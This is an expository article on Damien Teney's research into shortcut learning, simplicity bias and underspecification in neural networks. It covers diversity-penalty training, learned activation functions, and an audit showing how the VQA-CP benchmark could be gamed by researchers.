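# Damien Teney's research on shortcut learning and reliable AI generalization

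## Shortcuts, simplicity bias and underspecified tasks

Damien Teney is a research scientist at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland who studies how machine learning models behave on data they were not trained on. Since about 2020, he and his co-authors have investigated why neural networks often fit their training data with a rule their designers did not intend, and why the usual tests fail to reveal it. They have also tried to change which rule a network learns by altering its training procedure and design.

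A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. The arrangement of its components is its architecture. To make a network that classifies photos, researchers collect labeled photos and adjust the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the weights that minimize the average error on the training examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the network, (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n examples with their labels, and the loss L measures how far an output is from the correct label. Researchers usually do this with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each lowering the loss on a few randomly chosen examples. The ERM formula doesn't take into account how the network arrives at its answers.

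In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) explain their work with an example in which bird shapes and blue skies both predict the label "bird" perfectly, because every bird in the training photos appears against a blue sky and nothing else does. A network could classify every training photo correctly by recognizing the shape or by checking for blue, but the second rule would fail on a photo of a sparrow on a pavement.

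### Shortcuts and intended solutions

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, and they place it within a nested series of sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. The next set contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these fit only that data, which is ordinary overfitting. A network that had memorized the bird photos, for example, would fail on a new photo from the same collection. A smaller set contains the rules that also succeed on new photos of the same kind, including both the sky rule and the shape rule. Only the intended solution, the rule the designers wanted the model to learn, still works when the photos change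 in kind.

Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, usually because someone split one dataset at random into training and test sets. Test data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A network that relies on a shortcut does well on ID tests but fails OOD tests. Geirhos and colleagues stress that such a network does generalize, but in a way nobody intended. Alignment researchers describe a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

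Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with small images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules would have worked on in-distribution data: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. They concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have firm expectations about it.

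They trace shortcuts partly to the data and partly to how a classifier combines features. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts cows, and adding more photos does not remove this relationship if the cows in them stand on grass too. A classifier only has to tell the classes apart, so it can rely on any feature that suffices and ignore the others. For instance, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

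Which sufficient feature a network uses depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule among the many that fit the same data. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prior over functions, meaning that the method favors some functions before it has seen any examples. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the architecture, loss function, optimization method and training data all shape this bias. Teney's papers generally use the term only for properties of the learning algorithm, not the data. This makes his main argument easier to state, because one can hold the data fixed and ask what else determines the result.

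Geirhos and colleagues want OOD tests to become standard because ID tests cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. They say a good OOD test has a clear distribution shift and a well-defined intended solution, which rules out testing a photo classifier on white noise. The test should also be hard for most current models.

Apart from the stars and moons example, their article mainly organizes other people's findings. Teney and his co-authors also run interventions, in which they change the architecture, or change the training objective so that several models fit the same data in different ways, and then measure which features the resulting networks use. For example, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues replaced the activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that a network applies between its layers. His group has also examined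 the OOD tests themselves. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) argued that researchers can also game an OOD benchmark for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures.

### Simplicity bias

A common explanation for why a network relies on the sky rather than the shape is simplicity bias, the tendency of common neural networks to fit data with simple functions even when more complex ones predict equally well. Earlier work had credited this tendency for the success of neural networks. In 2020, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues set out to show its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, for which they first needed a precise definition of "simple".

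Their definition of simplicity relies on the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where a classifier's answer switches from one label to the other. A feature's simplicity is the minimum number of linear pieces in a boundary that achieves the best possible accuracy using that feature. If all bird photos exceed a certain amount of blue and no other photos do, a single threshold on blueness is enough, so the count is one. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a feature, separating them takes four thresholds, so the count is four. Nobody has done the count for bird shape as a function of raw pixels, but it is presumably much higher.

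Shah and colleagues then built datasets in which simple and complex features each predict the label perfectly. In one, each example consists of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separates the classes, while the other 49 each follow the five-band pattern. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some features across examples, which breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature brought accuracy down to 50%, the chance level for two classes, while shuffling all 49 complex features together made no difference. The networks therefore relied only on the simple feature, even though each complex one also predicted the label perfectly.

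They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of k units, under specified conditions on the initial weights and the amount of data. Of the network's d input features, one separates the classes with a threshold, one follows a three-band pattern and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the threshold feature have a magnitude close to 2/√k, while those on the banded feature are at most of order 1/√(dk log d), so the banded feature's relative weight approaches zero as d grows. This holds even when the gap between the classes is much narrower on the threshold feature, so a small change to the input can flip the trained network's prediction more easily than if it used both features.

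The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues added noise to it so that, at their default setting, a threshold could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while the banded features remained perfect predictors. By analogy, a few training photos of birds in trees might not be enough to make a network learn the shape rule. The analogy is loose because features in photographs are much less cleanly separated, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to other datasets and domains.

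They attributed the bias to SGD, and Teney's early papers also tied it to training. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) later revised this view. *Neural Redshift* found that untrained networks with random weights already represent mostly simple functions if they contain certain popular components. One of these is the ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This suggests that the bias comes at least partly from the architecture, which designers can change.

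### Underspecification

A third paper from 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, approached the problem from engineering practice. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out ID data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently out of distribution. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them.

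To test for it, they retrained the same pipeline after a change that should not matter, such as a new random seed (the number that determines the initial weights and other random parts of training). They then ran stress tests, which probe behavior that ID accuracy does not determine. These tests measured accuracy on particular subgroups, accuracy on corrupted images, or the response to two inputs that differ in one respect. Models with matching ID results had different stress-test results in every application studied, from computer vision and medical imaging to language processing and predictions from health records.

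D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a more familiar failure, in which good ID accuracy and the desired behavior conflict. Their examples include a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgment that the image might otherwise lack, so the most accurate model on ID data had to use it, and retraining would probably reproduce the defect. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) call this kind of conflict misspecification, meaning that the training objective favors a rule that lowers OOD accuracy. The bird example becomes misspecified if some of the birds are blurred or half hidden while the sky behind them is always blue, because the sky rule then makes fewer mistakes on ID data than the shape rule.

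The findings of Shah and D'Amour are in slight tension. If the simplicity bias is strong enough, every retraining produces a sky detector, so comparing models trained from different random seeds reveals no disagreement. The task is still underspecified, because a shape-based model would fit the data equally well, but ordinary training never produces one. Teney's group therefore trains sets of models with an added penalty for similarity.

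That penalty compares the models' input gradients. An input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input, so it is large where a small change to the input would alter the output. A sky detector has large gradients on the background pixels, while a shape detector has them around the bird.

### Why more data of the same kind do not help

Let s(x) be the shape rule's answer for a photo x, and b(x) the background rule's answer. On every training photo, s(x) = b(x) = y, so both rules have zero training error and ERM gives no reason to prefer either.

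Collecting more photos in the same way, even infinitely many, would not distinguish the two rules. Birds and blue skies always occur together in the distribution these photos come from, so the rules agree on every new photo. They also agree on a held-out ID test set, which is sampled from the same distribution.

The inductive bias determines which model training returns when several fit the examples equally well. With a strong simplicity bias, that is the model that relies on the sky.

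No single inductive bias would solve the problem for every task. The same photos and labels could be used for a task where the label means "clear sky", and a preference for shapes would then be a mistake. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note that color or texture is a sensible guide in real tasks such as recognizing traffic signs or segmenting medical images. They use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform as desired. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* draws on earlier work on causal inference to make the same point. The label depends on the bird and happens to occur with the sky, but a sample of photos and labels shows only which things occur together.

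Several kinds of additional information can close the gap. Photos from multiple training environments, such as coasts, forests and cities, help if the association between birds and sky varies across environments while the association between birds and shape stays the same. A counterfactual example changes one feature and keeps the rest. For instance, a single image of a sparrow pasted onto a brick wall and still labeled "bird" contradicts the sky rule. A small OOD validation set of street photos lets developers compare trained models. An expert can also inspect a model's input gradients and reject the model if it responds to the background.

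The last two options apply after training. Teney and colleagues therefore train a range of candidates on ordinary ID data and use the further information only in a separate selection step. Their experiments mostly report results under oracle selection, which picks the candidate that performs best on the test data. These results assume a perfect selection method, so they are an upper limit on what a developer could achieve with those candidates.

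The argument relies on assumptions that real datasets meet to varying degrees. Strictly, it requires a perfect correlation. If one training bird in fifty sits in a tree, the sky rule makes errors and ID data contain evidence against it, although the experiments with a noisy simple feature suggest that a network may rely on that feature anyway. The architecture must also be able to represent both rules, and the convolutional network could not represent a rule based on location. Teney and colleagues add that the argument applies to arbitrary tasks, and that knowledge of a specific task or dataset can sometimes narrow the possibilities enough to recover causal relations from ordinary data. They also assume covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, for example to include birds on pavements, but the correct label for any given input stays the same.

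A model may still learn the intended solution if its inductive bias happens to favor it. The 2025 study of activation functions found that the bias of ReLU networks is close to optimal for ID accuracy on classic image classification datasets, but Teney and colleagues count shortcut learning among the cases where the same bias does harm. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues accept that ID accuracy may still be a useful rough guide to OOD accuracy, because real data have structure that an argument about arbitrary tasks leaves out. In their view, it is not yet understood how far that guide can be trusted. They are just as wary of good OOD results, because a model trained on an underspecified task can pass one OOD test by accident and then fail on another kind of photo.

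## Controlled experiments on what networks learn and ignore

### Training models to differ

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues train all the models in a set together and add the penalty on similar input gradients to the ERM objective. They minimize

Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

where R(gᵢ) is the ordinary ERM error of model i, hₖ is the k-th training input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The input can be raw pixels or the output of a feature extractor, a shared network that turns each image into a list of features. The gradient ∇gᵢ(hₖ) is the input gradient of model i for its highest-scoring class.

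The dot product multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when two models respond to the same parts of the input in the same way, and zero when they respond to entirely different parts. Two sky detectors would therefore receive a penalty, while a sky detector and a shape detector would receive little or none.

The penalty applies only at training points, but it also affects predictions elsewhere. Close to a training input h₀, a model's output is approximately g(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇g(h₀). ERM pushes g(h₀) toward the same value in every model because they all fit the same labels. If their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as h moves away from h₀. Forcing the models' weights apart would not guarantee different predictions, since two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Teney and colleagues also expect the penalty to produce more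 complex models. They assume that ordinary training returns the simplest function that fits the data, so any different model must be more complex.

They tested this on collages of four tiles, each from a standard image dataset: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photos of objects (CIFAR-10). Each tile shows one of two classes. In the training images, all four tiles predict the label. In each of the four test sets, only one tile predicts the label and the other three show a random class, so accuracy measures how well a model uses that tile. The models were small fully connected networks that received the raw pixels.

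| Tile that predicts the label at test time | Best of 32 ordinary models | Best of 96 diverse models | Model trained with only this tile informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

The ordinary models used only the digit and were at chance on everything else. Common regularizers, which constrain training to improve generalization, barely changed this. The most effective, dropout, switches off random units during training and reached at most 55% on the three harder tiles. The larger number of diverse models does not explain the difference, because 32 did almost as well as 96. The last column gives a practical ceiling for this architecture, so the difficulty of the photos themselves accounts for much of the remaining error on CIFAR-10.

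The 95.8% and 61.7% figures come from different models. A model typically did well on one test set and poorly on the others, and even with the penalty, more models used the easier tiles than the harder ones. Teney and colleagues don't guarantee that a set will contain a robust model. A model might mix reliable and unreliable features if the set is too small, and each might learn only part of the intended solution if the set is too large. The method in their 2022 paper on underspecification reduced the number of models needed for the collages.

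The gains on photographs were much smaller. Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) is a dataset of six activities in which training and test photos have different settings, such as rock and ice for climbing. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1% with the diversity penalty, but two existing regularizers, which penalize large input gradients and large output scores respectively, reached 67.0%. The BAR result is therefore weak evidence for the benefit of diversity itself. Teney and colleagues respond that any one regularizer suits only some tasks, whereas a diverse set of models offers several solutions to choose from.

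Teney and his colleagues used PACS, a dataset of art, cartoons, photos and sketches, to train models on three styles and test them on the fourth. Averaged over the four styles, the best of their 64 models scored 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for the best of 64 ordinary models.

All these figures use oracle selection. Teney and colleagues defend this choice by saying they are measuring the best that any selection method, including future ones, could get from a set of models. They add that selection also affects other published results, because methods that don't improve test accuracy rarely get published. Their comparison is fair in one respect, since they also pick the best of 64 ordinary models. But the penalty produces both better and worse models, so a developer who cannot tell them apart gains less from it.

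They also checked whether the selected models were just lucky on one test set. They took the ordinary model and the diverse model that did best on PACS art images and used each to detect horses and people in VLCS, a different collection of photos. The ordinary model scored 74.6 and the diverse model scored 79.7, on a scale where random guessing gets 50 and perfect ranking gets 100. This supports the claim that the penalty produced a more general model, although finding that model still required labeled OOD images.

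### Criticism from later work on diversity

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) objected to the use of a pretrained feature extractor, because a classifier that uses its output cannot recover a feature the extractor has discarded. This objection applies to the experiments on photographs but not to those on collages, where the classifiers received raw pixels.

Pagliardini and colleagues also reran the method with two classifiers on images that paired one handwritten digit with another. With one choice of settings, the classifiers lost accuracy without learning either digit well, and with another they stayed accurate but hardly used the harder digit. Pagliardini and colleagues suspect that two networks can have orthogonal gradients (a dot product of zero) "while still encoding identical information". For instance, one classifier could read the top half of a digit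 and the other the bottom half. They acknowledge that more classifiers might do better, and Teney and colleagues used 8 to 96 on the collages.

Their own method, D-BAT, compares predictions instead of gradients. They train one model normally, then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabeled OOD images. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabeled image is −log(p₁q₀ + p₀q₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the first model's probabilities for the two classes and q₀ and q₁ are the second model's. The expression in parentheses is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer independently.

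On images that joined a digit to a CIFAR-10 photo, D-BAT raised accuracy in classifying the photo from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabeled images came from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when they showed other kinds of objects. Unlike the gradient penalty, D-BAT needs this additional data during training. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabeled images can introduce a new shortcut, because the second model may learn to tell them apart from the training images and disagree with the first model only on them.

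Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined this dependence more closely in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, which studied D-BAT and a related method, DivDis. They say both methods outperform gradient-based methods "by a large margin". D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was wrong on every unlabeled image, and DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right on half of them. Outside these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. A developer who does not know the shortcut would find it hard to check whether either condition holds.

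They also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. For n test images in two classes, there is a set of 2n − 1 labelings such that any two agree on at most half the images and none is right on more than half. A flexible enough network could fit the training data and still produce any of these labelings. So diverse training succeeds in practice only if the networks' inductive bias also favors useful features.

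Their experiments support this. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and training more models did not make up the difference. On a bird dataset with misleading land and water backgrounds, D-BAT scored 57.1% whether it trained two models or five. The best architecture also depended on the unlabeled images. With one set of them, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a fully connected network and 56.7% using a convolutional one. With another set, it scored 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using the convolutional one.

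Benoit and colleagues did not test Teney's method, and additional models did help somewhat on the collages. They too assumed oracle selection, so their results cover which models training produces but not how to choose among them.

### Simplicity bias without training

One of Benoit's co-authors, Liangze Jiang, later worked with Teney on architectures. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues had written that variations of architecture "have no effect on the simplicity bias". But in the later *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues found large differences between architectures before any training.

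Teney and his colleagues gave networks random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. A network with two inputs and one output assigns a number to every point on a square, so its function can be displayed as a grayscale image. One of their measures decomposes this image into waves and computes their average frequency, Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k), where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. Smooth images score lower than rapidly varying ones. They also decomposed the functions into polynomials and measured how well a standard algorithm could compress the outputs, and the measures agreed closely.

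ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with greater depth or larger weights. Complexity was lower with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. Multiplying internal values together raised complexity, and width had no effect.

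Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training. The aim is therefore to match a network's bias to the task, since a network with no bias has no good basis for filling the gaps between training examples.

To test whether these preferences persist after training, the researchers used a task in which the label depends on the remainder after dividing a sum by M. A smaller M makes the label alternate more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved only the version with the fewest alternations. On the others, they fit the training data but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned α, a constant that multiplies the input to each activation, φ(α(Wx + b)). Harder versions needed a larger α, which corresponds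 to a preference for more complex functions. Some activations failed at every α, so matching the network's preferred complexity to the task was not enough.

One shortcut experiment placed a handwritten digit next to a band of color. During training, the target was a number proportional to both the digit's value and the color's intensity. Two test sets separated these features by each randomizing one of them. With a small α, networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations learned the color more easily. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate α and fell beyond it, so greater complexity helped only up to that point. To choose the right setting, a developer would have to know that the digit is the intended feature.

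When Teney and colleagues trained an architecture biased toward simplicity, starting from weights that represented a complex function, training still did not lead to a complex solution. The starting weights alone therefore do not explain the preference for simple solutions. The researchers say their results do not invalidate earlier work on the biases of SGD, and that it remains unclear how those biases interact with the architecture's. Most of their networks were small, but the complexity of text generated by untrained versions of the language model GPT-2 also depended on their activation functions.

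### Learning the activation function

If activation functions affect which rule a network learns, a researcher can search for better ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues represent an activation function as a linear spline, a curve that joins about 50 adjustable points with straight segments. The curve can be smooth, jagged or periodic. An inner loop trains a network's weights while the curve stays fixed. An outer loop adjusts the curve to lower the error on separate validation data, then restarts with new random weights. It restarts because the function should work in later training runs as well as for one particular network.

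They first tried this on four classic image classification datasets, and the learned functions gave little or no improvement over ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended near GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that worked about as well, so ReLU is not the only good choice for these tasks.

The results changed when Teney and colleagues kept the images but had the network output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Learned functions now gave clear gains, and the more accurate networks represented more complex functions. The researchers measured complexity here by how much a network's output goes up and down along straight lines between training examples.

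Neural networks often perform worse than decision trees on tabular data (spreadsheet-like records with columns such as dates and categories). Across 16 such datasets, learned activation functions closed the gap. Applying a separate learned function to each input column did even better and sometimes surpassed the trees. The improvement came from abrupt changes in output at particular input values, which trees also produce. However, the best level of complexity varied by dataset, and ReLU networks did quite well on some.

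The largest gains were on arithmetic tasks known for "grokking", in which a network memorizes the training examples and generalizes only much later. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks. Networks with an activation learned jointly on 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLU networks. Those with an activation learned on a single task still averaged 54.0% across all 22, so much of the benefit transferred. Some of these networks got worse again with prolonged training, which Teney and colleagues could not explain.

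To study shortcut learning, Teney and his colleagues used collages with one MNIST tile and one CIFAR-10 tile. A ReLU network relied on the digit and was at chance on the photo. The researchers then learned two activation functions, one to favor the digit and one to favor the photo. Each shifted the network toward the intended tile, although the training images were the same. This is good evidence that the architecture helps to determine which feature a network learns. The method still needs additional information, because the researchers learned each function on validation images in which only the desired tile predicted the label. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the simpler feature.

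### The same question for transformers

Most of those networks were simple. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney and colleagues applied a similar search to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In the first stage, they replaced its GELU activations with adjustable curves. They sometimes also replaced softmax, the function that sets how much weight each earlier word or symbol gets. They trained the weights on most of the data and the curves on a held-out part. Several models with different random seeds shared the same curves, which discouraged solutions that worked for only one of them. In the second stage, they froze the curves and trained a new model from scratch in the standard way, on the same task or a different one.

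On four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task, the optimized transformers learned two to three times faster than standard ones. On some tasks they also varied much less between random seeds. Copying a sequence was harder, because standard transformers failed completely on sequences longer than those in training. Optimized curves improved an existing partial remedy but didn't fully solve the problem. The researchers tuned these curves on longer sequences than those used to train the weights, so this improvement also relied on OOD information.

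The new designs transferred poorly between algorithmic tasks. Most of the benefit carried over only to closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits reversed, and many designs did worse than a standard transformer on others. In the 2025 study, activations transferred well, perhaps because the tasks were more alike: each was a single operation on two numbers.

The gains were small for language. On simple children's stories, accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) rose by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points at 11 of 12 model sizes and fell by 0.1 points at the other. Replacing softmax gave no benefit. The optimized designs transferred well between language datasets. The relative gains were larger for computer code.

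Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer suits language much better than arithmetic. They describe their experiments as "tiny" compared with state-of-the-art language models and accept that the differences may vanish with more data. They think the results would still matter, because a better inductive bias could reduce how much data a model needs.

### When simplicity helps and when it harms

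The amount of data also affects whether simplicity helps. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, a rule p has a relative description length of L(p) + N·D(p), where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label it takes to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. A simple rule has a small L(p), while a more accurate one has a smaller D(p).

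Setting the costs of a shortcut and a more complex intended solution equal gives the amount of data at which the preference should switch:

N = (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended)

Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the sky rule but needs 0.1 fewer bits per photo to encode the labels. After 10,000 photos, the shape rule gives the shorter total description. If both rules predict the labels perfectly, the shape rule has no per-photo advantage, so its total description stays longer no matter how many photos are added. This agrees with Teney's argument that more data of the same kind cannot separate two perfect predictors, but it also implies that more data can help once the shortcut makes mistakes.

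The opposite can happen when the unreliable feature is the complex one. Marty and colleagues tested both cases with handwritten digits that also carried a color and a small watermark. The color was a simple but less accurate guide to the label, while the watermark was highly accurate but required memorizing many patterns. Networks trained on little data relied on the color rather than the digit, and those trained on more data relied on the digit. In the watermark experiment, simplicity bias kept networks relying on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes, but they switched to the watermark once they had enough examples to learn it.

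The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings. This strongly supports the theory on this benchmark, although real images rarely have such separable features. The trained networks also shifted gradually between features, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) question whether simplicity explains good generalization, even in-distribution. Classical learning theory proves that a learner choosing from a sufficiently limited class of models will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. Explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training returns, and according to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem connects this simplicity to generalization. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive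 assumption look like an established principle.

This criticism applies less to Teney's recent position, because he does not treat simplicity as good in general. *Neural Redshift* attributes the success of common networks to a match between their bias and real-world data, and the 2025 study tests that match one dataset at a time. But those tests compare architectures after training, and Teney and colleagues cannot yet predict beforehand which architecture will suit a dataset. They also found that ReLU and learned activations reached different accuracies on house numbers at the same measured complexity.

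## Evidence from benchmarks and real datasets

In the controlled experiments, Teney's group knew every shortcut because they had built them in. Nobody has a complete list of the predictive features in a real dataset, so researchers rely on out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks to reveal shortcuts. In 2020, Teney and his co-authors found that some methods scored higher on one popular benchmark without generalizing better.

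### An audit of visual question answering

Visual question answering systems usually pick from a list of a thousand or more answers, and they can often guess the right one from the wording of the question. For example, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" is "yes", so a model can get most of them right without using the image.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built the VQA-CP ("changing priors") benchmark in 2018 to penalize this shortcut. They sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They then grouped questions that shared both a type and an answer, and randomly assigned each group to the training or test set. As a result, answers that are common for a type of question in the training set tend to be rare for it in the test set, and vice versa.

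Many papers went on to report progress on VQA-CP, but *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* identified three practices that undermined their results:

- Researchers designed methods around the known construction of the test set, for instance by discouraging whichever answer was common in training.
- They tuned their models on the test set, because the benchmark had no official validation set.
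- They measured ID accuracy after retraining the model on VQA v2, so the ID and OOD scores came from two different models.

Teney and colleagues included three of their own earlier methods in the audit and noted that one, "unshuffling", scored highest on VQA-CP when it used the question openings that define the benchmark's split.

To show how much the first practice could achieve, they wrote a program that guesses without using the picture. For each type of question, it counts how often each answer appears in the training data, then draws an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the reciprocals of those counts. If 80% of the training answers for one type are "yes" and 20% are "no", the program answers "no" 80% of the time.

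| Method (accuracy in %) | OOD test, yes/no | OOD test, numbers | OOD test, other | ID, yes/no | ID after retraining on VQA v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from training frequencies | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 70.10 | 65.55 |
| Guessing from inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 55.36 | 64.11 |
| Trained baseline | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 79.45 | 77.66 |
| Trained baseline with random-image penalty | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 64.22 | 76.53 |

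Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It almost never answered the "other" questions correctly, because they have too many plausible answers.

The last two columns show that retraining hides the harm done by inverting the answer frequencies. On questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, inverting them lowers yes/no accuracy by almost 15 points. After retraining on VQA v2, the drop is under 2 points. VQA v2 pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common and inverting their frequencies has little effect.

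The random-image penalty in the last row resembles the methods researchers were publishing at the time. It trains a network to give the correct answer a low score when the question comes with the wrong picture. At the strength shown, overall OOD accuracy rose from 38.82% to 55.37%, above the best published result of 52.01%, but most of the gain came from yes/no and number questions. A weaker penalty raised OOD accuracy on "other" questions from 43.95% to 45.99% and lowered their ID accuracy by about 2 points. Teney and colleagues thought this might be a real improvement in generalization. Researchers who looked only at the overall score would have chosen the stronger penalty.

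Teney and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. They recommend holding out 8,000 training questions so that the same model can be tested both ID and OOD, and focusing on "other" questions, which are harder to game. For future benchmarks, they want several types and degrees of distribution shift and more than one summary score. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also recommends testing on multiple domains.

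### Finding features that ordinary training ignores

An OOD test can show that a model relies on a shortcut, but not what else the model could have learned from the same data. Teney and colleagues addressed this question in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022). They consider the largest set of models that have low error on training and ID validation data but nearly always disagree on OOD data. They define the degree of underspecification as this set's share of all the models that the architecture can represent.

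Taken literally, this definition allows at most two models when there are two classes, because at least two of any three models must agree on each image. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a looser indicator, the number of models they can train to fit the data under two constraints.

The first constraint makes the models independent by penalizing cos²θ, where θ is the angle between two models' input gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are orthogonal. The second constraint closes a loophole in the first. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, which researchers call the data manifold. Two models could have orthogonal gradients because they respond differently to changes that never occur in photos, such as one isolated pixel changing color, and still agree on every real photo. The method therefore also penalizes

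‖P(∇f) − ∇f‖²

where P projects a model's gradient onto the directions in which natural images vary. Teney and colleagues learn these directions from unlabeled images, ideally of the kind they expect at test time. On the collages, they used the training and test images together, so the method had access to the test images but not their labels.

They then fine-tune each model on only the pixels it is most sensitive to. Finally, they use distillation to train a new model on the pixels used by the best pairs of models. With eight models on the collages, the best model for each tile averaged 76.2% accuracy before fine-tuning and 85.4% after fine-tuning and distillation. Ordinary training averaged 62.5%, and training on data from the test distribution gave 85.5%. The group's earlier method reached only 79.2% with 128 models.

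Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. It contains microscope images of tissue, some with tumors, and the training and test images come from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only new linear classifiers on its features. The ordinary classifier scored 68.4% on the test hospitals. The best of 12 classifiers scored 74.6% with the independence constraint alone and 82.5% with the full method. The fixed network had therefore already extracted useful features that its original classifier did not use. An existing method, NoisyStudent, scored higher, at 86.7%. Gains were mostly small on GQA, a visual question answering dataset.

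These results again assume oracle selection. ID accuracy did not identify the best Camelyon17 classifiers, and different classifiers did best on the validation hospitals and the test hospitals. However, a small amount of labeled data from the test hospitals was nearly enough to choose the best ones. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the classifiers' accuracy on them correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set. This would help a hospital that can label some of its own images before using a classifier, but not a developer who doesn't know where the classifier will be used.

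### Choosing a model by its ID accuracy

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that an algorithm for out-of-distribution generalization is incomplete without a strategy for selecting models. It compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization matched the state of the art. The diversity methods are incomplete by this standard because they lack a selection strategy, and Teney and colleagues call their 2022 method a partial solution for the same reason.

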